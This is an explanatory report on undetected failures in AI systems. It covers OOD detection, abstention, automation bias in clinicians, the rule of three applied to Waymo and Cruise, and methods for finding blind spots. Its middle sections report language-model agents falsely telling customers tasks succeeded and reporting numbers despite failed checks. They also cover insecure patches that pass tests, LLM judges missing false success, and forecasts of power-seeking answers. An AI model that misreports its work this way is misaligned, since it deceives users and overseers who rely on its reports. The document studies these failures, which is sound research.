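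Li and colleagues argue that these detectors fail because they measure something other than whether an input is unfamiliar. Uncertainty reflects how hard it is to choose between the known classes. A classifier trained on cats and dogs will be confident about an aeroplane that shares the features it uses to separate them, and uncertain about an ordinary training photograph that contains two objects. Distance-based detectors can also fail, because the network may not have learned the features that set a new class apart. When the researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, a distance-based detector reached an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had never required the network to learn the features that distinguish a dog from a cat.

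More data and larger models help, but slowly. Training a classifier to be unsure about a sample of outliers also helps with many kinds of outlier, but in one experiment it cut accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered versions of familiar images. That makes it a poor choice for a hospital, which would much rather have a program that reads scans from a new machine correctly than one that only flags the machine as new.

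False alarms are also a problem. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a detector that passes 95 percent of familiar inputs and 60 percent of unfamiliar ones will flag 4,995 familiar inputs and 40 unfamiliar ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, and staff who had to investigate every flag would soon stop doing so.

Many blind spots lie inside the training distribution, where a detector for out-of-distribution inputs has no basis for flagging them. For example, the X-rays of collapsed lungs without chest drains came from the same source as the other X-rays.

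In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues examined whether a better algorithm could solve the detection problem. They extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection learnable if a single algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable level as the number of training examples grows, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration. They prove that detection is not learnable when the data are unrestricted. The algorithm trains only on familiar data, but if the two kinds of data can overlap, the best place to draw the line between them depends on what the unfamiliar data look like.

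Ruling out overlap is not enough either. Two hospitals could have identical training scans, none of them of children. At the first, scans of children are a normal part of the work and are missing from the sample by chance, while the second hospital's system should never receive them. An algorithm would build the same detector from the same scans, so the detector must be wrong about children at one of the hospitals.

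Detection can still be learned under narrower conditions. For detectors built from standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that when familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, since a fixed number of pixels and colours allows only so many pictures, but the number is so large that the guarantee has little practical value. More usefully, they show that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

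Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They allow the number of examples needed to vary from case to case, instead of requiring one number that suffices for all. Under this looser requirement, detection is learnable if familiar and unfamiliar data are guaranteed to be some minimum distance apart. An absence of overlap alone is not enough, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. These results fit the experiments fairly well. A detector on a chest X-ray program can probably catch a photograph of a cat, but it has much less chance of catching a chest X-ray that differs from the training scans in one small but important way.

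### Declining to answer

Abstention is a broader safeguard than out-of-distribution detection, because a system can decline to answer for any sign of trouble. In the usual arrangement, the system answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise hands the case to a person. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) gives the two standard measures:

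coverage = cases answered / all cases

risk = wrong answers / cases answered

Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and should lower risk. Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong, a risk of 5 percent. If it hands its 200 least confident cases to people and those include 40 of the errors, coverage falls to 80 percent and risk falls to 10/800, or 1.25 percent. But if most of the errors come from a blind spot and carry high confidence, the 200 cases might include only five errors. Risk on the remaining scans then rises to 45/800, or 5.6 percent, even though people are reading a fifth of the total.

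Any comparison of two systems has to hold coverage (the share of questions they answer) equal, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues for language models. Otherwise a system can look accurate by declining most questions.

Abstention therefore depends on whether errors receive lower confidence than correct answers. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) explain that the top softmax percentage is a limited guide because it is a single number. One of their networks computes it from 768 internal values, and for any given image, small changes to those values affect the percentage along only one direction out of 768. They added a second signal, the distance between an image's internal values and those of correctly classified training images of the same predicted class, leaving out the directions that vary most. The combination ranked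 errors at least as well as the percentage alone in 382 of 385 test conditions, but the gains were small. Of two versions of one network, the one with worse confidence scores gained 0.42 percentage points of AUC and the other gained 0.08. Gains were largest, and matter most, on natural changes in the images.

### Fluent failures

A classifier at least produces a percentage that someone can inspect, but a language model usually returns only text, in which an invented fact reads just like a real one.

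Models differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this on factual questions that a model cannot answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, gave a wrong answer to 59 percent of such questions. The firm's October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, gives 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

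Suppose two models each fail to answer 300 of 1,000 questions correctly. If the first gives a wrong answer instead of declining in 59 percent of those cases, it produces 177 wrong answers. At a rate of 4 percent, the second produces 12 and declines the other 288. The two have the same gaps in knowledge, but users can see most of the second model's gaps because it declines to answer. Whatever the theorem on guessing by base models implies, a finished product can evidently signal its failures much more often than its competitors do. However, the test covers only factual questions, and a low rate on it does not show that a model will also report trouble when carrying out a task.

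Models increasingly work as agents that call other software and act on the results. An agent searching a public research database may get the name of a filter slightly wrong. Many databases ignore a filter they do not recognise, count every record and return the total with a success code. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 such services and found that 11 gave a plausible wrong result for at least one mistake that is easy to make. One count was 691 times too large.

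They then asked agents built on seven openly available models how many of 400 catalogue records met certain conditions, while the catalogue software silently miscounted. Some agents received help, including the result of a check that the records meeting a condition and the records not meeting it added up to the total. If the software reports that 400 records meet the condition and 400 do not, in a catalogue of only 400, the filter is not working.

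| Help given to the agent | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None | 74.0% |
| Instructions to inspect each result | 72.3% |
| A warning that the result failed the check | 70.1% |
| The warning, with permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| The software withholds any result that fails the check | 1.7% |

After the warning, the agents' average stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40 percent of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, but the agents still reported the number. Allowing them to abstain greatly reduced wrong answers on average when combined with the check, but had almost no effect without it. Even with both, the share of wrong answers ranged from zero to 59 percent depending on the model. Three newer OpenAI models were wrong 70.2 percent of the time without help, so more recent training had not removed the problem.

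The researchers put a fault into every run they counted, so these percentages are not everyday error rates. The fault also began in the catalogue, not in the model. The experiment isolates the habit of giving a number even after a clear sign that it is wrong. Breaking that habit also leaves tasks unanswered. When a quarter of the tasks contained faults and the software withheld the agents' bad results, the agents answered only 67 percent of all tasks, and 3.3 percent of those answers were wrong.

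Agents also report success after failing. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight families of models, mostly from late 2025. The final state of the simulated database showed whether the agent had done the job. Agents failed in 1,730 conversations, and in 616 of these (36 percent) they claimed success in the closing message, for example by telling a customer that a refund was on its way when no refund existed. The share ranged from 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often used its written reasoning to explain why the action must have worked.

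Using another language model to judge the conversation barely helped. Advani tested five models with several sets of instructions, and none exceeded an AUC of 0.65 at telling false success from real success. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of completion. A simple statistical classifier trained on word patterns reached an AUC of about 0.83. Reviewers who checked the tenth of conversations it ranked most suspicious would have seen 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent using the best judge. However, half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it lost much of its accuracy when moved from airline to retail tasks.

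This problem affects third parties more directly in software repair. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) had seven agent programs write or repair code with known security risks. They confirmed that in 170 of 1,030 runs, the code worked as required but was still insecure. One patch added a length check and renamed some variables but left in the command that gave an attacker access. Reviewer agents in the same programs failed to stop the confirmed cases. Every run used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, so the 17 percent rate is weak evidence about current systems. The people exposed to such a flaw include everyone whose data passes through the repaired software.

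Evidence from systems in daily use is thinner. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classifies 53 percent of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent. Some of these, such as the British Post Office's faulty accounting software, did not involve deep learning. The collection also cannot include incidents that nobody ever noticed.

The most detailed record comes from *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026). Wu runs a personal assistant that uses language models to summarise news, research and notes, and documented every silent failure over eight weeks. There were 22, lasting from 13 hours to 60 days. In four of them, the system turned an internal fault into a plausible falsehood. Once, a damaged character caused a request to fail, and the software stored the error messages where its notes should have been. A language model then read the messages and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face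 platform crisis", named after a company that hosts AI models. The assistant delivered the analysis in a routine digest.

Wu's 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks caught almost none of the 22 failures, including the falsehoods. This is partly because the study counted only silent incidents, and a fault that a test caught would not have become one. The more informative finding is that a person reading the output found about 70 percent of the failures, often because a digest looked shallow or had not arrived. These results come from one system, whose owner classified the incidents and wrote the study with an AI assistant's help.

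Wu then tried to automate that reader, in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026). The new program combined fixed rules with a language model that had to quote its evidence word for word. The rules recognised all six test examples of known fabrication patterns and raised no false alarms on four clean ones, but they missed all four examples of new patterns. By then the log held 24 incidents, and 16 had left no text for such a program to read. During development the program produced ten silent failures of its own.

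### The person who is supposed to check

Wu's log suggests that people are good at detecting errors, but most experiments on people who supervise machines are less encouraging. Even people who aren't lazy can develop automation complacency. If one output in a thousand is wrong and each takes a minute to check, a reviewer works for almost 17 hours, on average, to find one error. Anyone with other duties will begin to skim or, like the operator in Tempe, stop looking.

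*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) shows how people can miss the failures of an automated system they are supervising. Volunteers in a simulated cockpit steered and managed fuel while an automated system watched the instruments, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose system had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than those whose system varied in reliability. When watching the instruments was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the system was. This suggests that people miss failures because their attention is divided and their expectations have settled, and that they can supervise well when the job is designed for it.

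A wrong suggestion can also mislead someone who is looking carefully, an effect researchers call automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system but chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the correct rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct on 20 percent of the images, moderately experienced ones on 25 percent and very experienced ones on 46 percent.

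Experience helped, but even the best group misrated more than half of the images that came with a bad suggestion. The experiment carried no consequences for patients, and a wrong rating is not always a missed cancer. The suggestions were also wrong unrealistically often, which could have skewed the results in either direction. Frequent errors give people more reason to be suspicious, and in practice a radiologist may go weeks without seeing one.

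The later paper *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect with language models. The researchers gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained errors that the researchers had inserted. Those doctors scored 73 percent for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85 percent for the others. A 20-hour course on using AI, which all 44 had taken and which included checking its output, may have reduced the harm but did not prevent it.

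Long use of a system may also weaken the skill needed to check it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. It compares 795 examinations from before the introduction with 648 from after, all done without the software. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

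The study did not assign examinations at random, so the drop might have other causes, such as a different mix of patients or a heavier workload. The study also measured doctors' performance without AI, not whether they noticed the software's mistakes. If the loss of skill is real, though, doctors who have come to rely on the software's marks are also less likely to find a growth it leaves unmarked.

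Human review works better when the reviewer has an independent idea of the right answer and time to apply it. Wu knew what a proper digest should contain and set aside half an hour a week solely for reading the output. In Advani's simulations, false success made up 45 to 48 percent of failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3 percent in telephone-service tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. The telephone-service result comes from one setting with 15 cases, so other differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. The radiologist who noticed the missing chest drains had a similar advantage, because the cases under review were already known to be mistakes.

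Missed cases are the hardest errors to notice. A false alarm prompts someone to look again, and the second look usually exposes the mistake. When a program misses a collapsed lung, the doctor receives a normal result among many and has no particular reason to reopen it. The patient, sent home untreated, may never learn that software read the scan, and so is unlikely to complain as a customer would about a missing refund.

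## Why do tests and a good record miss it?

Because individual misses rarely come to light, developers and regulators tend to judge a system by totals, such as the number of scans it has read or miles it has driven without a known failure. Before the crash in Tempe, Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times without killing anyone. Even that record is compatible with a fatal crash about every 17,000 trips.

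### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of cases, and each case is an independent draw from the same mix. The chance that it gets through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, we can set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. A program that reads 300 scans correctly probably fails on fewer than 1 percent of scans. For Uber's 50,000 trips, the limit is 3/50,000, or about one failure in 17,000 trips.

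"95 percent confidence" here means that a program with a failure rate of 1 percent would get through 300 scans without an error only about one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that a program with no errors fails less often than that. If twenty suppliers each offered a hospital a program with a 1 percent failure rate, we would expect one of them to have a perfect score, and the hospital would probably buy that one.

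The rule also applies only to the average failure rate. Suppose a program reads 10,000 test scans without an error, so that its overall failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. A kind of scan that makes up one in a thousand would appear about ten times in the test, and from ten correct answers we could conclude only that the failure rate on that kind is probably below about 26 percent. A kind that makes up one in 100,000 would probably not appear in the test. A program that always misread that kind would still have a 90 percent chance of a perfect score, and would then make about 100 of these errors in every ten million scans.

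All this assumes that somebody checked the n results. If a hospital never hears about the collapsed lungs its software missed, it knows only that nobody has complained, which is much weaker evidence than a run of correct answers.

### Driving hundreds of millions of miles

Road deaths are a good test of the rule because they are rare per mile and hard to overlook. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show how their safety compares with that of human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. The table gives the results for this question and two harder ones, at 95 percent confidence.

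| What the miles should establish | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20 percent lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

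The mileage in the last row would also give an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The required mileage rises steeply for smaller improvements, reaching 215 billion miles for a 5 percent reduction in deaths.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. They concluded that nobody could establish safety by test-driving before releasing the cars to the public.

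Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo's cars had driven a little over 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026), and 271.3 million by the end of June. At that pace, about 50 million miles a quarter, the total would have passed 275 million in early July. The fleet now covers 275 million miles in less than a year and a half, but reaching 11 billion would take more than 50 years.

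Driving more than 275 million miles does not answer even the easiest of the three questions. That figure applies only if nobody dies, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and its figures imply about three crashes causing either, compared with about 58 for average human drivers over the same distance in the same places. The human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used is also a poor match for robotaxis because it covers the whole country and includes freeways and motorcycles.

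The evidence is much stronger for injuries, which are more common. Waymo reports seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected from human drivers, and nine that injured a cyclist, compared with 65. These counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. Most of the people in them were bystanders in the sense used here, so on this evidence Waymo's cars make the streets they use safer for third parties.

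*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, reaches a similar conclusion from about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. After removing duplicate reports and scrapes too minor for a person to report to the police, the researchers found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin the cars crashed 4 percent more often than people. The Austin sample was small, so the increase there may be due to chance, but a four-city average can hide large differences between cities. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so researchers cannot make the same comparison for them.

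Even a very good record covers only the conditions the cars have driven in. None of the five areas in Waymo's data gets much snow, and its human benchmarks exclude freeways. For a condition with no trials, n is zero and the rule of three sets no limit on the failure rate. Waymo could gather this evidence only by driving among people who had not agreed to take part. The results favour the company so far, but nobody could have known they would when the cars first drove near pedestrians.

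### Failures too rare to test for

The safety of human driving is close to the limit of what testing can establish. At 25 miles per hour, human drivers' death rate is one death in about 3.7 million hours. Engineers who design flight controls aim for far greater reliability, such as a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. In their classic 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that no test can confirm such a figure.

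A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing over ten hours fails on average once in about ten billion hours. Someone testing a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. At 25 miles per hour, all of Waymo's driverless driving comes to about 11 million hours, roughly a thousandth of the ten billion.

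Software improves as testers fix its faults, but that trend can't practically stand in for the missing data, because each remaining fault causes failures less often than the one before and so takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli projected the trend using data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure on a given input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight-control target after 23 fixes, but at ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

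Several separately written programs can run together so that one can cover for another. Their combined failure rate would be tiny if they failed independently. However, to check that they do, testers would need to see the programs fail together, and those joint failures are too rare to observe.

Butler and Finelli do allow that testing can confirm very low failure rates for a system that receives few inputs in use and can be tested much faster. If the system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target drops to 1.3 years. Medical software that reads scans has some of this advantage, because a computer can feed it stored scans around the clock.

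The difficulty is then getting enough correct labels. The public collection behind the chest-drain study had 112,120 X-rays. Even if a program had read every one correctly, and every label had been right, the developer could conclude from the rule of three only that its failure rate was below about one in 37,000. To show a rate below one in a million, the developer would need three million correctly labelled scans and no errors.

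Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence research laboratory, replies in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a number on reliability in at least one meaningful case. He thinks they should do so when they can, though it is unlikely to be practical every time. The two positions are compatible because tests can often check a claim of one failure in 10,000 cases, while a claim of one in a billion usually rests on something other than tests.

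### When the software or the streets change

Every calculation so far assumes that the system stays the same and that the test cases come from the same mix as the cases it will meet later. Butler and Finelli point out that if the chance of failure varies over time, testers need to do even more testing, because they have to estimate that chance separately for each period.

A software update breaks the first part of the assumption. Waymo approves each new release of its driving software separately, so its 271 million miles combine the records of many versions. Suppose a company replaced its software every quarter and drove 50 million miles with each version. A quarter without a death would only set an upper bound on that version's rate of about 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate in 2013.

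Discarding all the earlier miles would be too strict, since most updates leave much of the system's behaviour unchanged. But carrying the whole record forward would be risky, since the 50 image classifiers that matched on ordinary photographs still differed on pixelated ones. Developers can replay old recordings through new software, as Uber did with the data from Tempe. This will show whether an old failure has returned, but it cannot reveal a new failure on a kind of scene missing from the recordings.

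Companies that rent a model from a supplier may not know when it has been updated. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Assurance*, a guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, that a cloud provider can quietly update a language model and so change the behaviour of every product built on it. A product may then fail tests it passed the day before, although its developers have changed nothing. Badagi and colleagues recommend running the tests continuously, and treating one pass as weak evidence and weeks of consistently high scores as stronger. Continuous testing would catch a decline on the kinds of case the tests include, but not on kinds that nobody thought to include. The advice is based more on experience with such products than on measurements.

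The second part of the assumption fails when the world changes, as it does for Good–Turing estimates. For example, we can't use miles driven this year to put an upper limit on how often a car will misjudge a type of delivery robot that first appears next year.

### Finding groups of errors

Waiting for rare failures to turn up is slow, so researchers have developed ways to look for them. One family of methods, called slice discovery, searches test results for groups of errors with something in common. Its main advantage is that developers don't have to list suspected groups beforehand, because blind spots often involve groups they haven't thought to suspect.

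Plumb and colleagues describe several such methods and introduce one of their own, PlaneSpot. It works in steps:

1. Run the network on labelled images that it did not train on. Errors on the training images are a poor guide, because the network may have memorised the answers.
2. Turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images near one another. PlaneSpot takes these numbers from the network's second-to-last layer.
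3. Compress each list to two numbers, so that every image becomes a point on a flat map.
4. Add the network's confidence in the right answer as a third number, and run a standard clustering program. Images that look alike to the network and go wrong together should land in the same cluster.
5. Rank the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors. A cluster with 40 errors among 50 images scores 0.8 × 40, or 32, while one with 50 errors among 500 images scores only 0.1 × 50, or 5.
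6. Show the top clusters to a person, who looks for the shared feature and names it.

With the collapsed-lung network, a good result would be a cluster of missed cases in which a radiologist noticed that none of the patients had a chest drain. The radiologist would then need to check on new scans whether the network tends to miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, because the cluster might contain only its few errors on a group it mostly handles well.

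Plumb and colleagues measured how much four of these methods find by testing them on networks with planted blind spots. Some of the networks were trained on computer-drawn pictures and others on photographs. On computer-drawn pictures, each method could propose up to ten groups. A planted blind spot counted as found if the proposed groups that lay at least 80 percent inside it together covered at least 80 percent of it. The researchers lowered both thresholds to 50 percent for photographs, which are harder.

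| Method | Share found, computer-drawn pictures | Share found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 |

The best method missed about half of the planted blind spots in photographs, even with the easier pass mark. Spotlight fell from second place to third. Domino held up better partly because it takes its embeddings from CLIP, a separate model already trained on a huge number of ordinary photographs. More generally, no clustering program can separate two kinds of image that have nearly the same embedding, and a network that ignores a feature may well give nearly the same embedding to images that differ only in that feature.

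All four methods did worse when a network had more planted blind spots. They often merged two blind spots into one group, leaving a person to interpret a mixed group with no obvious name. Most also did worse on narrow blind spots, such as elephants with people, than on broad ones, such as zebras. Both results are discouraging because a real network presumably has many blind spots and the narrow ones are the most likely to go unnoticed. The researchers also cite experiments in which fixing one blind spot made the network worse on another, so a developer who finds and fixes only half of them could leave some people worse off.

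These figures date from 2022, and planted blind spots may differ from those that arise on their own. *CB-SLICE* recovered the known failures in its test models, which suggests that later methods are better, but it used different models and failures, so its results are not directly comparable with these. A list of known failures also leaves out any that every earlier search missed.

People may be better than clustering programs at finding groups in PlaneSpot's flat maps. When Plumb and colleagues looked at the maps for several large image collections, they could see known blind spots as separate patches, many of them too small or oddly shaped for a standard program to pick out. They suggest letting a person draw the groups by hand, though nobody had yet tested systematically whether this works better.

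Like ordinary testing, every method of this kind can find only failures that are in the test set. If a kind of scan makes up one in 100,000, a test set of 10,000 scans probably contains none, so there would be nothing to cluster.

### Learning from people's corrections

A driving program encounters situations that nobody has labelled, but a person can watch it and object to its actions. Ramakrishnan and colleagues at MIT and Microsoft used such objections to learn where a program has blind spots. Their example was a driving program that cannot tell whether a street has an ambulance on it.

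The researchers collect feedback in two ways. A person can do the task while the program compares each action with what it would have done. A difference suggests an error but doesn't prove one. Or the program can do the task while a person steps in whenever it makes a mistake or is about to. Either way, each situation, as the program represents it, collects a list of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels.

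The labels for one situation will often conflict. Suppose an ambulance is present one time in ten. Driving on is then acceptable nine times in ten, so a majority vote marks the situation as safe. Majority voting makes sense when several people judge the same fact and the one who disagrees is probably mistaken. Here the conflicting label comes from a case where an ambulance was present, and the vote discards the only evidence of the blind spot.

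Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead used the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a method for combining unreliable labels. Here it assumes that situations are of two hidden types, safe ones and blind spots, and that each type receives the label "unacceptable" at its own typical rate. The algorithm estimates those rates from all the labels, uses them to reclassify each situation, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

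A made-up example shows how this differs from a vote. Suppose that 5 percent of situations are blind spots, that blind spots are labelled "unacceptable" 15 percent of the time, and that safe situations are labelled "unacceptable" 1 percent of the time because the person labelling them slips. If a situation has three "unacceptable" labels out of 20, that pattern is about 250 times more likely for a blind spot than for a safe situation. After allowing for how uncommon blind spots are, the chance that this is one is about 93 percent, although the vote was 17 to 3 in favour of safe. With only one "unacceptable" label out of 20, the chance would be about 4 percent.

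The researchers then trained a classifier on the results to flag likely blind spots in situations nobody had watched. They tested the method in simple video games, with a simulated person giving the corrections. Those conditions are very different from a city street, where a human supervisor can get bored. The operator in Tempe was looking at a phone, and the method can't learn from a mistake that the supervisor doesn't see. The example also shows that one objection in 20 may not be enough, so a rare error has to happen several times before the method can learn it.

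### Automated search in large models

Another approach is to train a second program to make the first one fail. *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, 2024) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. In the paper's image experiment, the program chooses among 125 combinations of rotation, darkness and colour saturation to apply to a photograph. It earns a reward when a classifier mislabels the changed photograph.

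The reward depends on the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer:

reward = K × ln(confidence / (1 − confidence))

The searching program's reward for finding an error is zero at 50 percent confidence, about 2.2 × K at 90 percent and about 4.6 × K at 99 percent, where K is a constant. It loses one point for a correct answer. The program therefore learns to look for confident errors, which are the most likely to pass unnoticed in use.

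The search has two stages. The first jumps widely to find regions where the model fails. The second starts from one point and makes small changes, with a penalty for each step, so it tends to find the shortest route to a failure. An engineer can use this to learn how much darker a scene has to get before the classifier fails.

Sagar and colleagues apply the same idea to language and image generation. For a program that summarises text, the searcher chooses among 16 alterations, such as adding spelling mistakes or changing the tense of verbs. For Stable Diffusion, a program that draws pictures from written requests, the searcher combines personal attributes, professions and places to look for poor or biased images. People scored these images, giving 1,000 pieces of feedback. A person also decides which failures matter. For example, if a car fails equally in snow and rain but will be used in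 a tropical city, only the failures in rain need fixing. The developers can then retrain the model to reduce the failures that matter.

A searcher of this kind can cover far more combinations than a human tester, but it explores only the features somebody gave it. Rotating and darkening X-rays would not have revealed that a network relied on chest drains. A developer could try all 125 combinations by hand, so training a searcher is worthwhile only when the list of features is much longer. The searcher is also rewarded for any failure it finds, whether that failure would occur daily or once in a century, so its results are a poor guide to how often the system would fail.

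### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) aims to estimate how often such behaviors occur. A developer may try a few thousand requests before releasing a language model that will receive billions. If 1,000 test requests produce no dangerous answer, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 on the rate, which would allow three million dangerous answers in every billion.

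The researchers learn more from the same test by measuring how close each request came to causing a failure. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that got a harmless answer may have had a small chance of getting a dangerous one. They estimate that probability for each test request and study the highest values. The highest probability rises as the number of requests grows, regularly enough that the researchers can extend the trend to larger numbers of requests than they tested.

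To illustrate the pattern with invented numbers, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand (10⁻³) chance. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in requests, and in the type of trend the researchers fit, it would halve again with each further tenfold increase. The riskiest of 10,000 requests would then have a chance of about 10⁻¹·⁵, or 3 percent, and the riskiest of 100,000 a chance of about 18 percent. Testers could therefore have predicted that 18 percent risk from a test of 1,000 requests, even if none of them produced a dangerous answer.

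Jones and colleagues tried this on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and taking actions to gain power. They forecast the risk for up to a thousand times as many requests as the test contained, and were usually within a factor of ten of the risk they then observed. That is rough, but for a developer deciding whether to release a model, the difference between one failure in a million requests and one in a thousand matters more than the exact figure.

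The forecasts still depend on the test requests resembling those that users will send, and a user who deliberately looks for a weakness can send very different ones. The tester also has to specify the dangerous behaviour in advance to estimate its probability. Developers can therefore use the method to predict that a known kind of failure will appear at scale, but not to estimate the probability of a failure that nobody has thought of.

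## Which harms reach people who never chose the system?

Failures that nobody thought to test for often go unnoticed until they hurt someone. The cases below are among the best documented, but a blind spot in the strict sense explains only some of them. In others, people already knew of the weakness, or a person supplied the wrong answer. In a few, nobody outside the organisations involved has enough evidence to tell whether a blind spot was responsible.

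### Injury on the road

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the cause and published the analysis in January 2024. The software had classified the impact as a side collision. The car was programmed to pull out of traffic after such a collision, but it should have stayed where it was. A camera captured the woman's legs, but the software did not track them as part of a person. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what.

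The Cruise crash comes close to a blind spot in the strict sense. The software might well have made the same mistake about anyone trapped under the car, and there is no sign that Cruise knew about the problem. People wrote the rule that the car should pull over after a minor collision, and the rule is sensible. It did such damage here because the software had lost track of the pedestrian, much as in Tempe.

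When Cruise recalled its 950 cars that November, it estimated that a similar collision could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had driven about five million miles. By the rule of three, that many miles without such a collision would only have put the rate below about one in 1.7 million miles, so test driving was unlikely to reveal the problem. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full study behind the IIHS results, identifies this crash and the one in Tempe as the two that shut down driverless programmes.

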